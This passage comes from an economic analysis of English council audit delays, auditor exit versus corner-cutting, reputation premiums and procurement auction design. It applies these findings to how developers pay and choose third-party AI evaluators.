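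### Other causes of the delays

The fee cuts are only one of several possible causes of the delays. Most of the reduction had taken place by 2015/16, yet 95% of audits for 2016/17 were on time. If low fees caused the delays, they did so either after several years or only once something else had changed.

The first change was to the deadline, which the government moved from the end of September to the end of July for the 2017/18 accounts. That left auditors two months instead of three, and the share of audits finished on time fell from 95% to 87%. The earlier deadline can't explain the later delays, since auditors had four months for the 2021/22 accounts and still finished only 12% on time.

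Auditors missed 43% of the deadlines for 2018/19, the last of which fell in July 2019, before Covid. Covid then made the delays worse because staff fell ill, auditors couldn't visit offices, and councils had large emergency grants to account for.

The accounting rules are also only part of the explanation. Auditors have had to check difficult valuations of roads, offices and pension funds since councils adopted international standards in 2010/11, and for years they did so on time.

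Tougher regulation is a more plausible explanation for the delays. After corporate collapses such as that of the contractor Carillion, the FRC expected auditors to do far more work on valuations. Its first full cycle of reviews under the new system covered the 2018/19 accounts. Fees were cut by 23% that same year, and punctuality fell more sharply than in any other year before Covid, so the English figures alone can't separate the effect of regulation from that of the fee cut.

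The argument about low fees depends on the gap between the fee and the cost of good work. The tender lowered the fee and regulation added work, so both widened the gap. These effects compound. If a fee falls by 23% while the work grows by 20%, the fee per hour falls by 36%. Fee variations closed part of the gap, and the share of completed audits that cost more than the scale fee rose from 36% in 2018 to 91% in 2023. But firms told Machin and colleagues that getting a variation approved was slow and hurt their cash flow. For 2020/21, PSAA left the scale fee unchanged while admitting that most if not all bodies would probably have to pay extra.

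Low fees are one cause of the staff shortages. The people the National Audit Office consulted in 2021 described high turnover, especially among qualified accountants, and said the reasons included stress, relatively low rewards and a feeling that nobody valued the work. By 2021 most of the partners qualified to sign off a council audit were over 50. But councils' own finance departments had also lost staff, for reasons unrelated to audit fees.

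Councils may also have contributed to the delays. An auditor can't finish on time if the draft accounts arrive late or full of mistakes, and some audit firms blamed poor record-keeping. Some councils had also bought commercial property or lent to businesses, which made their accounts much harder to audit. In 2023 the National Audit Office said it had no published information on the punctuality or quality of draft accounts, so it couldn't say how much of the delay was the councils' fault.

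### Scotland and Wales

Scotland and Wales had Covid and similar accounting rules too, and they also have central bodies that set audit fees. By 30 June 2024, Scotland had completed 88% of its council audits for 2022/23 and Wales 91%, compared with 32% in England, according to Brackley and colleagues. (Elsewhere their report implies 87% and 86%. Wales has only 22 councils, so its two figures differ by a single audit.)

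Only 19% of the Scottish audits and 50% of the Welsh ones met the deadline, but their delays were much shorter than England's. Among completed audits for 2021/22, the average delay was 45 days in Scotland, 99 in Wales and 296 in England. The difference predates Covid, since only one Scottish audit and two Welsh ones were late for 2018/19.

Brackley and colleagues conclude that England's mistake was to hand its audits to private firms and split the oversight among several organisations. In Wales, the public body Audit Wales has done every council audit itself since 2020/21. In Scotland, Audit Scotland, also a public body, takes turns with private firms, each auditing a council for some years at a time. England has no public auditor for councils. Brackley and colleagues also object that the English firms raised their rates after failing to deliver, which they call a reward for failure.

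The firms, however, told Machin and colleagues that the old fees had little connection with the cost of the audits, that the risks were high, and that the councils' accounts were often poor. Redmond and the parliamentary committee broadly agreed about the fees. On this view, private firms could have done the audits if England had paid enough for them.

The comparison with Scotland and Wales doesn't settle the matter because, unlike England, they both kept public auditors and never cut fees so deeply. In 2018 the Wales Audit Office reported that its fee rates had fallen 5.6% after inflation since 2014/15. By 2023/24, the average fee was about 12% higher than in 2011/12 in Scotland and 17% higher in Wales, though Brackley and colleagues had to estimate the early Welsh figures from the Scottish ones. Over the same period, the average fee in England fell to about two-thirds below its 2011/12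 level, then rose to 35% above it.

The comparison shows that central fee-setting is not enough on its own to ruin an audit system, but low fees might be. It is also evidence against Covid and the accounting rules as the main causes. It is weaker evidence against tougher regulation, because the FRC's inspections of major local audits cover only England.

The outsourcing explanation is hard to square with the history of the English audits, because private firms did all of them from 2012/13 and were almost always on time until 2016/17. Brackley and colleagues reply that the system worked while costs were falling and failed as soon as it came under pressure. That is plausible, but a defender of the firms could make the same argument about the fees.

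In 2022/23, an English audit director's hourly rate was practically the same as in Scotland and Wales, so the firms' time wasn't obviously underpriced. This seems to favour the Sheffield side, but that rate applied to extra work. The scale fee could still have been too low if it assumed too few hours, as the growth in fee variations suggests it did.

Scotland's rotation of auditors offers a better test, because the same council gets a public auditor for some years and a private one for others, under the same central body. If the private audits are later or worse than the public ones, private provision is itself a problem. If they are just as good, England's trouble lay in what it paid or how it organised the market. Brackley and colleagues don't make this comparison.

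Low fees were probably necessary for the collapse of English council audits, but not sufficient. They left the firms with no slack when tougher regulation and then Covid required a great deal of extra work. A public auditor would probably have limited the damage, since it could have taken over audits the firms didn't want and given PSAA an alternative to paying their price.

### Whether the better firms left

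Deloitte and BDO each had about 6% of the market by value under the 2017 contracts and none after the 2022 tender. If the better auditors were the ones that left, these two firms should have been better than Grant Thornton, EY and Mazars, the three large firms that stayed.

Deloitte and BDO, the firms that left, were no more punctual than those that stayed. For the 2019/20 accounts, Deloitte finished 38% of its audits on time and BDO 42%, while the firms that stayed ranged from 37% to 54%. Together, the firms that left were on time for 21 of 52 audits (40%), and those that stayed for 198 of 434 (46%). A difference that small could easily be chance, and punctuality is a poor guide to how many errors an auditor finds, since a firm may be slow because it is careful.

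Inspections could in principle show which firms are better, but the FRC's 15 inspections in 2019/20 covered seven firms, and about two audits per firm is too few to tell.

The firms' reasons for leaving don't fit the argument well either. Deloitte mentioned the contract terms, problems with regulation, and difficulty attracting and keeping skilled staff. The staffing problem may be about money, but a firm that only wanted a higher fee could have asked for one in 2022, when price counted for just 20% of the marks and the successful bidders got 151% more. One of the firms that won no contract told Machin and colleagues that "no acceptable price was high enough for us to participate". Such firms, whose reservation fee had risen above any realistic offer, also mentioned bad publicity and the fact that an auditor can't resign from a council audit.

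The replacements don't look obviously worse. KPMG, a much larger firm than BDO, took 14% of the market, and its clients include London boroughs and other complex councils. Two newcomers, Azets and Bishop Fleming, won about 7% between them. PSAA had created small lots of simpler audits to attract firms like these, and so far they audit only district councils, the smallest kind. In a survey by Machin and colleagues, 88% of the councils and other bodies that replied were satisfied with the auditor they got, and half were satisfied even with the fee. But councils can't judge the quality of an audit very well, and some were just relieved to have an auditor.

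Good auditors may have left as individuals while their firms stayed in the market. The qualified accountants who moved to other work in the same firms, or to jobs elsewhere, presumably had better alternatives than the colleagues who kept auditing councils. Their departure would not change the name on the audit report or the firm's place in the market statistics. The National Audit Office also heard that new staff had to repeat their predecessors' work, which would help to explain the delays. These are the opinions of people in the trade, and nobody compared the work of those who left with that of those who stayed. Such departures matter more in AI evaluation because the organisations are small. One with 20 people could lose its three best testers and keep its contracts.

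Higher fees can't immediately bring back qualified auditors who have left. The number of partners qualified to sign off local audits rose only from 98 to 99 between spring 2021 and the start of 2023, even though 20 new ones registered. One interviewee complained to Machin and colleagues that everyone was "pinching staff from each other". When qualified people are this scarce, a new firm may add little capacity.

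### The Local Audit Office

Redmond had recommended a single new regulator that would buy the audits, manage the contracts and check the quality. The government rejected this in 2021. It left the purchasing with PSAA and planned to give the leading role to a successor to the FRC, which it did not expect to exist before 2024.

In December 2024 the new Labour government returned to something closer to Redmond's idea by proposing a Local Audit Office, possibly with some public auditors working alongside the firms. Brackley and colleagues want to go much further, with public auditors doing up to 70% of the work by 2030. They think this would limit private fees and rebuild expertise that the state lost when the Audit Commission closed.

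PSAA still describes the office as a future body. It expects the office to have more freedom than PSAA to set and vary fees, and to take over the code that defines an audit and the regulation of auditors' performance. Giving one organisation all three roles should make it harder for a purchaser to save money on fees while a separate regulator demands more work, as happened from 2018/19.

It also creates a new temptation to cut audit work. PSAA says that reducing the amount of audit work is essential to controlling fees, and an office that writes the audit code can make any fee adequate by requiring less. Some of the work may be unnecessary. Council finance staff told the National Audit Office that they got little use from the extra checks on property and pension valuations. But an office under pressure to save money could drop useful checks too, and because it would also grade the auditors,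 its inspections might not reveal the loss.

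## Leaving the market or cutting corners

Deloitte and BDO left English council audit, but most of the visible damage came from firms that stayed and finished late. Instead of leaving, an underpaid seller can take longer, do less, or move its best people to better-paid work while keeping the contract. Premise 5 of the argument about low fees is that good evaluators who can't get their reservation fee leave rather than stay and cut corners. If they stay and cut corners, quality still falls, but the buyer gets no warning from departures, and the remedy is different.

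### Two ways for average quality to fall

Suppose there are 100 evaluators. Half of them detect 80% of flaws and half detect 40%, so the average detection rate is 60%. The buyer then cuts the fee. Half of the good evaluators leave, and all the evaluators that stay drop some tests, which lowers each one's detection rate by 10 percentage points.

That leaves 25 good evaluators and 50 poor ones. If none of them had cut corners, the average would be (25 × 0.8 + 50 × 0.4)/75, or 0.53. Cutting corners lowered each evaluator's figure by 0.10, so the average is 0.43. Exit accounts for 0.07 of the fall and cutting corners for 0.10.

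A buyer that sees only average quality can't tell how much of a fall comes from evaluators leaving and how much from cutting corners. To separate them, it has to compare the work of the evaluators that stayed before and after the fee cut. Even then, the split is clear only if all evaluators cut corners equally. If the good evaluators lost 0.20 and the poor ones nothing, the average would fall to 0.47. Following the evaluators that stayed would attribute 0.07 of the fall to cutting corners, while starting with all 100 evaluators would attribute 0.10. The second figure is higher because it includes the corners that the departed evaluators would have cut if they had stayed.

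The remedies differ because an evaluator that has dropped some tests can run them again on the next job. Someone has to check that it does, since an evaluator that skipped tests undetected at the low fee may keep skipping them at the higher one. Checking its files will reveal the missing tests. This check helps much less after good evaluators have left, because the poor ones that remain may have run every test they know. The buyer then needs to bring good evaluators back and be able to recognise them. In the example, restoring careful work alone would raise the average from 0.43 to 0.53, and bringing back the 25 good evaluators alone would raise it to 0.50.

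### What an underpaid evaluator drops first

An evaluator that cuts corners will probably neglect the parts of its work that the client doesn't measure, rather than do everything slightly worse. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) uses the example of teachers to explain why. Teachers paid according to their pupils' test scores may spend more time on the basic skills in the tests and less on curiosity, creative thinking and speaking well. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece may make more pieces of worse quality, or neglect the machines.

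In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the worker cares about the total effort spent on all tasks, so a stronger reward for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the reward for competing tasks should be. A fixed wage can be best even when some of the output is easy to measure.

The buyer of an evaluation can count the tests and see whether the report arrived on time, but it can't count the attacks that the evaluator might have thought of or the odd results that nobody followed up. Suppose a fee pays for 20 days of work, with 8 spent on the standard tests and the report and 12 on an open-ended search for unknown flaws. If the buyer cuts the fee by 40%, it pays for only 12 days. The tests and report still take 8, so the search shrinks by two-thirds, to 4 days. If each day of searching reveals a tenth of the remaining hidden flaws, the share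 found falls from 72% to 34%, even though the report contains the same tests and still arrives on time.

This example assumes that the evaluator won't spend more on a job than the fee brings in. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model doesn't imply this, because it deals with how pay varies with results, not with the amount of pay. In their model, a flat fee affects only whether the worker accepts the job and how the two sides share the gains. Cutting the fee alone would therefore make evaluators leave but wouldn't make those who stayed work less. A non-profit with donors might also search for the full 12 days whatever the developer paid.

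Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another does the rest. A developer could pay one firm for each standard test it runs and another a flat fee for the open-ended search. That would stop the tests from crowding out the search, but it wouldn't give the second firm a reason to search hard.

### The profit that makes careful work worthwhile

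One such reason is the fear of losing future business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when that fear is enough to make a firm keep its promises about quality. They assumed that no court enforces those promises, that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, and that once a firm cheats one customer, all the others find out.

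Even then, a firm will cheat if the price only just covers the cost of good work, because it would lose no profit if its customers left. Customers foresee this and pay only for the lowest quality they can verify. Good work is therefore sold only at a price above its cost. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who in 1776 attributed the high wages of goldsmiths and jewellers to the precious metals people entrusted to them.

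To calculate the size of this premium, let *S* be what an evaluator saves by doing a job badly, *m* its profit on a job done well, *q* the probability that a bad job is discovered, and *i* the interest rate. Suppose the evaluator does one job a year and loses all its future work if a bad job is discovered.

A profit of *m* every year, starting next year, is worth *m*/*i* today. (At 10% interest, $100,000 in the bank earns $10,000 a year, so an income of $10,000 a year is worth $100,000.) By doing a job badly, the evaluator gains *S* now and has a probability *q* of losing *m*/*i*. Careful work pays if

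*q* × *m*/*i* ≥ *S*

which rearranges to

*m* ≥ *iS*/*q*

The table shows the profit needed if poor work saves $60,000 and the interest rate is 10%.

| Chance that poor work comes to light | Profit per job needed for honesty |
|---|---|
| 100% | $6,000 |
| 50% | $12,000 |
| 25% | $24,000 |
| 10% | $60,000 |
| 5% | $120,000 |

In Klein and Leffler's model, a firm that cuts corners is always exposed, as in the top row, but they note that the premium must be higher when customers share information imperfectly. AI evaluation is probably nearer the bottom of the table, because a clean report from a careless evaluation is exposed only if someone later finds the flaw and traces it to the evaluator.

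Delay in exposing poor work makes this worse. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (Shapiro 1982), reputation works imperfectly because it rewards good work only after a lag. If poor work came to light two years later than in the example, the profit needed at a 10% chance of exposure would rise from $60,000 to $72,600. More frequent work lowers the profit needed on each job. An evaluator with twelve jobs a year would need a profit of only about $5,000 on each, because it would have much more future business to lose. An evaluator that depends on one large assignment a year needs a much higher fee to have the same incentive to be careful.

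Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, shows that the premium both discourages sellers from cutting quality and repays them for building a reputation. A buyer that cuts the premium as waste also reduces the reward for becoming a trusted evaluator.

Ash, the thorough firm from the earlier examples, illustrates how this affects premise 5. Suppose a careful job costs Ash $200,000, including what its people could earn elsewhere, and a careless one costs $140,000. Suppose also that careless work has a 10% chance of being discovered and that, for now, Ash cares only about profit.

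| Fee | What Ash does |
|---|---|
| $260,000 or more | Takes the job and works carefully |
| $140,000 to $260,000 | Takes the job and cuts corners |
| Less than $140,000 | Leaves |

If a buyer bargains Ash down from $260,000 to $210,000, Ash still accepts, and the fee still covers the full cost of careful work, but Ash no longer has a reason to work carefully. So quality can fall before any evaluator leaves. Premise 5 is false for this version of Ash, because it leaves only when even careless work loses money.

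Premise 5 requires an Ash that won't do careless work at any price, perhaps because its staff would be ashamed of it. Klein and Leffler deliberately leave out this kind of motive. This Ash works carefully for $200,000 and leaves the market below that. If its staff also get satisfaction worth $30,000 from the work, they will do it carefully for $170,000, which is still more than the $140,000 a careless firm would accept. At a fee of $150,000, the principled firm leaves and the careless one remains. This limits Heyes's argument that low pay selects devoted people, because devoted evaluators may accept less money but can't make careful work as cheap as careless work.

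In Allen's *Reputation and Product Quality* (1984), no seller tries to undercut the others, because customers know that a lower price would make poor work more profitable than good work and would refuse it. A developer could reason the same way about the fees it offers evaluators and stop bargaining before the premium for good work disappeared, but a developer that only wants a certificate has no reason to.

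Reputation can also reward evaluators for missing flaws. *Reputation and Product Quality* (Rogerson, 1983) shows that good firms can end up with more customers, even when customers judge quality imperfectly after buying, because fewer of their customers leave dissatisfied. But a developer may be dissatisfied because the evaluator found a flaw.

Buyers have alternatives to paying a premium. Taylor and Wiggins (1997) contrast two ways in which manufacturers buy parts. In the American system, many suppliers bid for large orders, and the buyer inspects the goods and can reject them. In the Japanese system, the buyer places small orders with a few long-standing suppliers and doesn't inspect. A buyer of evaluations that uses competitive bids to drive down the fee, and then doesn't inspect the work, has neither the inspections of the American system nor the long-standing supplier relationships of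 the Japanese system to protect quality.

MacLeod points out that repeat business isn't generally the most efficient way to enforce quality, and that paying for performance can often do better. For example, a client might pay an evaluator for each flaw found. But this would run into Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem, because the evaluator would look for flaws that are easy to find and count.

### Credit ratings after a third agency grew

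If profit protects quality, anything that reduces profit should reduce quality, even when every seller stays. Credit ratings provide a test of this. A rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the rating. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated the market until a smaller agency, Fitch, expanded. Among companies in a typical industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

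Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, compared how the older agencies' ratings changed as Fitch's market share grew, using the fact that it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, Fitch's average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in air, water and truck transport.

Ratings from Moody's and S&P became more generous where Fitch gained market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade for about one company in five. The figure was about one in nine when Becker and Milbourn compared each company with itself over time and adjusted for changes in its finances. The ratings also became a poorer guide to the interest rates investors demanded.

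The ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch's share was high. There, companies that S&P rated as speculative were only 2.2 times as likely to default within three years as companies it rated investment grade, compared with 7.7 times where Fitch's share was low.

Moody's and S&P stayed in the market and rated almost every corporate bond that Fitch did, so a change in who did the rating can't explain the decline. Becker and Milbourn attribute it to competition, which reduced the future profits from a good reputation. They didn't observe how hard the analysts worked. The agencies may have given more generous ratings because they still saw the risks but became less willing to report them. That would lower the detection rate mainly because they reported fewer of the risks they found, rather than because they found fewer.

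Fitch might also have grown fastest where ratings were getting worse for some other reason. But Becker and Milbourn found no link between its growth and an industry's profits or borrowing. Accounting figures predicted default just as well where Fitch was strong, so defaults hadn't simply become harder to predict. The matter is still disputed, and *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines the evidence on Fitch's share and weighs it against the view that agencies won't sacrifice their reputations by inflating ratings.

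Competition doesn't always have this effect. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which insurance company ratings became more informative after S&P entered a market that previously had only one agency. Competition also seems to improve share analysts' forecasts. But investors pay for those forecasts indirectly and can soon check them, whereas a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it. AI evaluation is more like bond rating than share forecasting when the developer pays and mistakes take a long time to appear.

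### Fee pressure in company audits

Company audits offer evidence on fees themselves. Ettredge, Fuerherm and Li (2014), in *Fee pressure and audit quality*, measured fee pressure as a company's estimated normal audit fee minus the fee it paid. If a company would normally pay $1 million but paid $850,000, the fee pressure was $150,000. In 2008, during the recession, companies with more fee pressure had more misstatements in their audited accounts.

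An earlier version of the study covered nearly 2,000 companies, almost half of which paid lower audit fees in 2008, according to the trade publication Compliance Week. In that version, the link with misstatements appeared among clients of smaller audit firms. As in England, some fees fell while the work grew. Some companies paid less even though their profits had fallen or their business had become more complicated, which usually makes an audit more expensive.

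This looks like cutting corners, since auditors granted concessions to clients and kept auditing them. But a company in trouble has reasons both to press for a lower fee and to misstate its accounts, so the lower fee may not have caused the misstatements. Misstatements also don't show how many hours the auditors worked. Porter (2020), in *Bank audit fee pressure during the financial crisis*, found that banks also put significant pressure on their auditors' fees. This suggests that the pressure was widespread, but not that it did harm.

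Audit firms can respond to fee pressure by shifting staff time to other work. Erik Beardsley and his co-authors studied 561 audit offices from 2004 to 2013, as Compliance Week reported. Offices under fee pressure put more emphasis on other services, such as consulting, and those that did so had more misstatements among their audit clients. The decline in audit quality occurred in large offices. Consulting is more profitable than auditing, according to *When fee-pressured audit offices focus on non-audit services, financial statements suffer* (Roddel, 2018). A firm that makes this shift stays in the market but gives its audits less attention. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer should restrict outside work most tightly when it can't easily measure the work it is paying for. An audit client can't restrict its auditor in this way, which gives a reason to expect the shift.

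Other research suggests that the choice of auditor matters more than the fee for a particular job. In *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018) predicted each company's audit fee from its characteristics. They then split the unexplained part into the amount by which the auditor tended to charge more or less than others across its clients, and an amount specific to the job.

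Clients of more expensive auditors had more reliable accounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in an auditor's general premium was associated with a 16% to 26% lower likelihood of a material misstatement. A higher fee for a particular job was not associated with fewer misstatements, and in some tests it was associated with more. To check whether more expensive auditors had attracted safer clients, Moon and colleagues looked at unaudited interim reports. Clients of more expensive auditors had to correct these more often, so they seem to have been riskier, if anything.

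A client that wants a better audit should therefore hire a more expensive auditor rather than just pay its current one more. If this applied to AI evaluation, losing the good evaluators would do more harm than underpaying those that remained. But an auditor may charge extra for a job because the client is risky, which would hide any benefit from the extra work. Moon and colleagues also compared high and low fees, while Ettredge and colleagues studied a recession in which clients demanded fee concessions. An auditor has probably planned its work to fit a fee that is always modest, but it has to leave something out when its fee falls suddenly.

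Moon and colleagues found that the link between an auditor's fee premium and its quality weakened in later years. Auditors became more alike in quality but still differed in price, and clients became more willing to dismiss the expensive ones.

### When the poorer auditors leave

The best-known study of auditors leaving a market found that the worse auditors were the ones that left. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) replaced the American audit profession's self-regulation with inspections by the PCAOB. *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (DeFond and Lennox, 2011) found that more than 600 small auditors, each with fewer than 100 clients registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission, then stopped auditing such companies.

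Auditors that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer reviews or broken PCAOB rules, and they got worse reports from reviewers and inspectors. Their former clients were more likely to get a going-concern opinion (a warning that the company may not survive) from the next auditor.

This is the reverse of quality exit, because the Act raised the cost of being a poor auditor rather than reducing the reward for being a good one, as a fee cut does. Suppose a good evaluator needs $70,000 for a job, a poor one needs $40,000, and the fee is $80,000. If the buyer cuts the fee to $60,000, the good evaluator leaves and the poor one stays. Now suppose the fee stays at $80,000 but a regulator starts inspections. The good evaluator spends $5,000 on getting its files in order and still makes $5,000. The poor one would have to spend $45,000 to reach the standard and would lose $5,000,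 so it leaves. One evaluator leaves in each case, so a count of departures would not distinguish the two.

Some of DeFond and Lennox's measures may exaggerate how bad the departing auditors were. An auditor that already planned to leave had little reason to comply with the PCAOB's rules, and more going-concern opinions could reflect greater caution rather than better judgement.

Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, checked the result against the clients' accounts, looking at how often clients had to restate them and at discretionary accruals, the entries that depend most on management's judgement. On these measures, the small auditors that left were no worse than the small firms that took over their clients. Both studies may be right if the departing auditors kept poor files but had honest clients. So the evidence that inspections drove out auditors with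 poor records is stronger than the evidence that their exit made company accounts more accurate.

The auditors that stayed may also have improved. *Has SOX enhanced non-Big 4 auditors' ability* examined whether audit firms outside the four largest allowed more questionable accruals when they depended more on the client. Before the Act, the lowest tier of these firms seemed to give way to clients they depended on more. Afterwards, neither that tier nor the one above it did. This apparent improvement happened in the same years as the departures, so a simple comparison of audits before and after the Act would have mixed the two effects.

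The mix of sellers can also get worse while fees are rising. Audit firms outside the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) did 22% of the audits of Britain's listed companies, banks and insurers in 2020 and 40% in 2024, according to the FRC's *Audit market and competition developments* (2025). The average fee for these audits rose by 27% in 2023 and 7% in 2024. The FRC still sees a gap in quality between the largest firms and the rest. If the Big Four detected 80% of errors and the others 60%, the shift in market share alone would lower the average detection rate by almost four percentage points. However, the FRC believes that audit quality in the UK has improved since 2018.

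The Big Four still earned 91% of the fees in 2024 for 60% of the audits, nearly seven times as much per audit as other firms. Most of that gap must reflect the size of their clients. But it also means the strongest firms can give up many small jobs without losing much money. An average fee for the whole market wouldn't show what had happened to the small clients.

When some sellers leave, the incentives of those that remain also change. Gerakos and Syverson estimated that if a large audit firm disappeared from the American market, weaker competition could raise fees by $0.3 billion to $0.5 billion a year, when public companies were paying $11 billion in total. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, the extra profit would give the remaining firms more reason to protect their reputations. But a bad reputation hurts a firm only if its customers can go elsewhere, so quality could suffer when very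 few sellers are left. And if a single buyer keeps the fee down after others leave the market, the remaining firms get no extra profit.

### What AI evaluators are likely to do

A commercial AI evaluator that loses part of its fee will probably cut corners before it leaves. Its poor work is seldom discovered, and no inspector like the FRC reads its files. An inspector could even make premise 5 truer, because an evaluator that can't cut corners and can't afford to do the job properly has to leave or charge more.

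The behavior of mission-driven evaluators is harder to predict from these models. METR takes no fees from developers, so it has no profit on a job to protect. It could lose the confidence of its donors and colleagues by doing poor work. It could also lose access to unreleased AI models, but developers control that access and may withdraw it over an unwelcome report as well as a bad one.

Evaluators can also do less and disclose it, as SecureBio did when it got less time than agreed to test GPT-6 Astra. Its detection rate was presumably lower as a result, but readers of its report knew to rely on the findings less. Disclosing a cut is much less harmful than hiding one of the same size, and it has little downside for the evaluator if the contract allows it to publish the terms of its work.

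Contract length also affects whether sellers leave or cut corners. English council audits ran late from the first year of the five-year contracts, but Deloitte and BDO didn't drop out until the next tender. Sellers can also change what they report without leaving, as the pollution auditors in Gujarat did when their terms of appointment changed. An AI evaluator under a long contract can't respond to rising costs by leaving, so any early damage will be in the work. A buyer that relies on resignations to show that its fee is too low may not find out until the contract ends.

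## Rules for buying quality that cannot be seen

Premise 6 of the argument about low fees is that neither purchasing rules nor money from other sources keeps good evaluators in the market. The buyer chooses the purchasing rules. Even if it can't judge quality, it can decide whether to take bids or set a fee, which evaluators to admit, and what an evaluator loses if someone later finds a flaw it missed.

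### Why the lowest bid is often the worst

Many public bodies must award contracts to the lowest bidder. In Kellogg Insight's *How to Award Contracts When You Are Concerned about Quality*, the economist Nicola Persico warned that this attracts "fly-by-night operations starting up with a post-office box". In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1992) found that lowest-bid auctions typically deliver the lowest quality on offer when only the sellers know their own quality.

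If better evaluators need higher fees (premise 2), the evaluator that finds the fewest flaws can afford to bid lowest. In the earlier schedule, detection rates are evenly spread from 0 to 1 and an evaluator's reservation fee is $100,000 times its detection rate. Suppose the lowest bidder wins and is paid the second-lowest bid. Each evaluator does best to bid its true reservation fee, because its bid affects whether it wins but not the fee it receives if it does. The table shows the average result for a buyer that would pay $300,000 for a detection rate of 1.

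| Rule | Detection rate | Fee | Value to the buyer | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auction, 2 bidders | 0.33 | $67,000 | $100,000 | $33,000 |
| Auction, 4 bidders | 0.20 | $40,000 | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Auction, 9 bidders | 0.10 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $10,000 |
| Random choice at $100,000 | 0.50 | $100,000 | $150,000 | $50,000 |

When the cheap suppliers are also the poor ones, extra bidders can leave a buyer worse off, though they usually help, because each one is another chance for a worse supplier to win. Lopomo, Persico and Villa (2023), in *Optimal Procurement with Quality Concerns*, confirm that this can happen in standard auctions.

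Mission-driven evaluators could reverse the result. Suppose one evaluator in ten has a detection rate of 0.9 and works for free, while the rest follow the schedule. With two bidders, the auction gives an average detection rate of 0.44, and a random choice gives 0.54. With nine bidders, a mission-driven evaluator wins 61% of the time, and the auction's average rises to 0.59. So the lowest bid can be a good choice if enough excellent evaluators charge little. But METR, the obvious candidate, has too few staff to take every job it could win.

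### When a set fee beats an auction

Manelli and Vincent (1995) worked out when a buyer should not use an auction. They found that the best rule is often to put the sellers in order and make each a take-it-or-leave-it offer in turn. At a price of $100,000, the first evaluator on the list always accepts, so a randomly ordered list gives the result in the last row of the table.

At a set fee of $40,000, the buyer moves down the list until an evaluator accepts, and the average detection rate is 0.2, the same quality at the same price as an auction with four bidders. A set fee therefore protects quality only if it is high enough for the best evaluators to accept.

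A buyer can't select good evaluators by favouring high bids, even though good evaluators should bid more. Poor evaluators can bid high too, and they would gain more from winning because their costs are lower. If the buyer knows nothing about quality, the most it can do for good evaluators is choose at random. Random choice can stop them from leaving, but it can't raise the average detection rate above that of the whole pool, which is 0.5 here.

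*Optimal Procurement Design* (Zhang, 2025) restates Manelli and Vincent's result as a test. When quality is evenly spread, the buyer subtracts twice the evaluator's reservation fee from what the evaluation is worth to it. If the difference rises with quality, the buyer should choose an evaluator at random and pay a fee that all of them would accept. If it falls, the buyer should hold an auction with a maximum price. The reservation fee counts twice because an offer that attracts a slightly better evaluator also raises the pay of all the worse ones, who would have worked for less.

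For the $300,000 buyer, the difference is $100,000 times the detection rate. It rises with the detection rate, so this buyer should choose at random. Competitive bidding suits buyers with little at stake in quality, such as one that mainly wants a certificate. Suppose any report is worth $50,000 to this buyer, and a detection rate of 1 adds another $100,000. The difference is then $50,000 minus $100,000 times the detection rate. It falls as the detection rate rises, so this buyer's best rule is an auction with a maximum fee of $50,000.

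Other buyers fall in between, because finding most of the flaws matters more to them than finding the last few. In an example from Lopomo and colleagues, put in this report's terms, the buyer values an evaluation at $400,000 × *d* − $200,000 × *d*². Raising the detection rate from zero to 50% is then worth $150,000, and raising it from 50% to 100% is worth only $50,000. For such a buyer they propose a "lowball lottery auction", which sets a floor under the bids. If two evaluators compete and both bid the floor, the buyer picks one at random and pays it the floor price. Otherwise the buyer hires the lower bidder and pays it the higher bid.

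| Rule, with two evaluators | Detection rate | Buyer's gain | Gain to buyer and evaluators together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction without a floor | 0.33 | $33,300 | $66,700 |
| Auction with a floor of $75,000 | 0.40 | $36,800 | $77,200 |
| Random choice at $100,000 | 0.50 | $33,300 | $83,300 |

The $75,000 floor is best for the buyer, but random choice is best for the buyer and evaluators combined, because part of what the buyer saves under the floor comes out of the evaluators' pay. Lopomo and colleagues show that a buyer generally wants a lower floor than the one that would maximize both sides' combined gains. Neither column includes the harm that a missed flaw might do to other people. Counting that harm would be a reason for an even higher floor.

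Certain Italian authorities throw out the lowest and highest bids for public works, and the remaining bids are so close together that the winner is nearly random. Lopomo and colleagues cite research by Decarolis in which these contracts tended to have fewer delays and cost overruns than contracts that went to the lowest bidder. However, throwing out extreme bids lets bidders settle on any price, since the buyer discards any bid that departs from it. The buyer can avoid this by announcing a price floor in advance. Estache, Foucart and Serebrisky (2025), in *Can Lotteries Improve Procurement Outcomes?*, argue for more use of lotteries in public purchasing but describe the evidence so far as modest.

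All these calculations treat an evaluator's quality as fixed. An evaluator that wins a $100,000 job in a lottery could still cut corners, and the lottery itself gives it no reason not to. But *Teaching an Old Dog a New Trick* (Albano, Cesi and Iozzi, 2017) shows that a buyer that comes back regularly can adjust the highest bid it will accept to get quality that no court could verify. As with Klein and Leffler's premium, the seller works carefully to protect its future profits.

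### Scoring quality along with price

A buyer that can measure quality can use a scoring auction instead of a lottery. It announces how it will weigh price against quality, and each supplier bids a price and a quality level. Asker and Cantillon (2010) credit Che with showing in 1993 that such an auction can be the best way to buy, at least when suppliers' hidden costs differ in only one respect.

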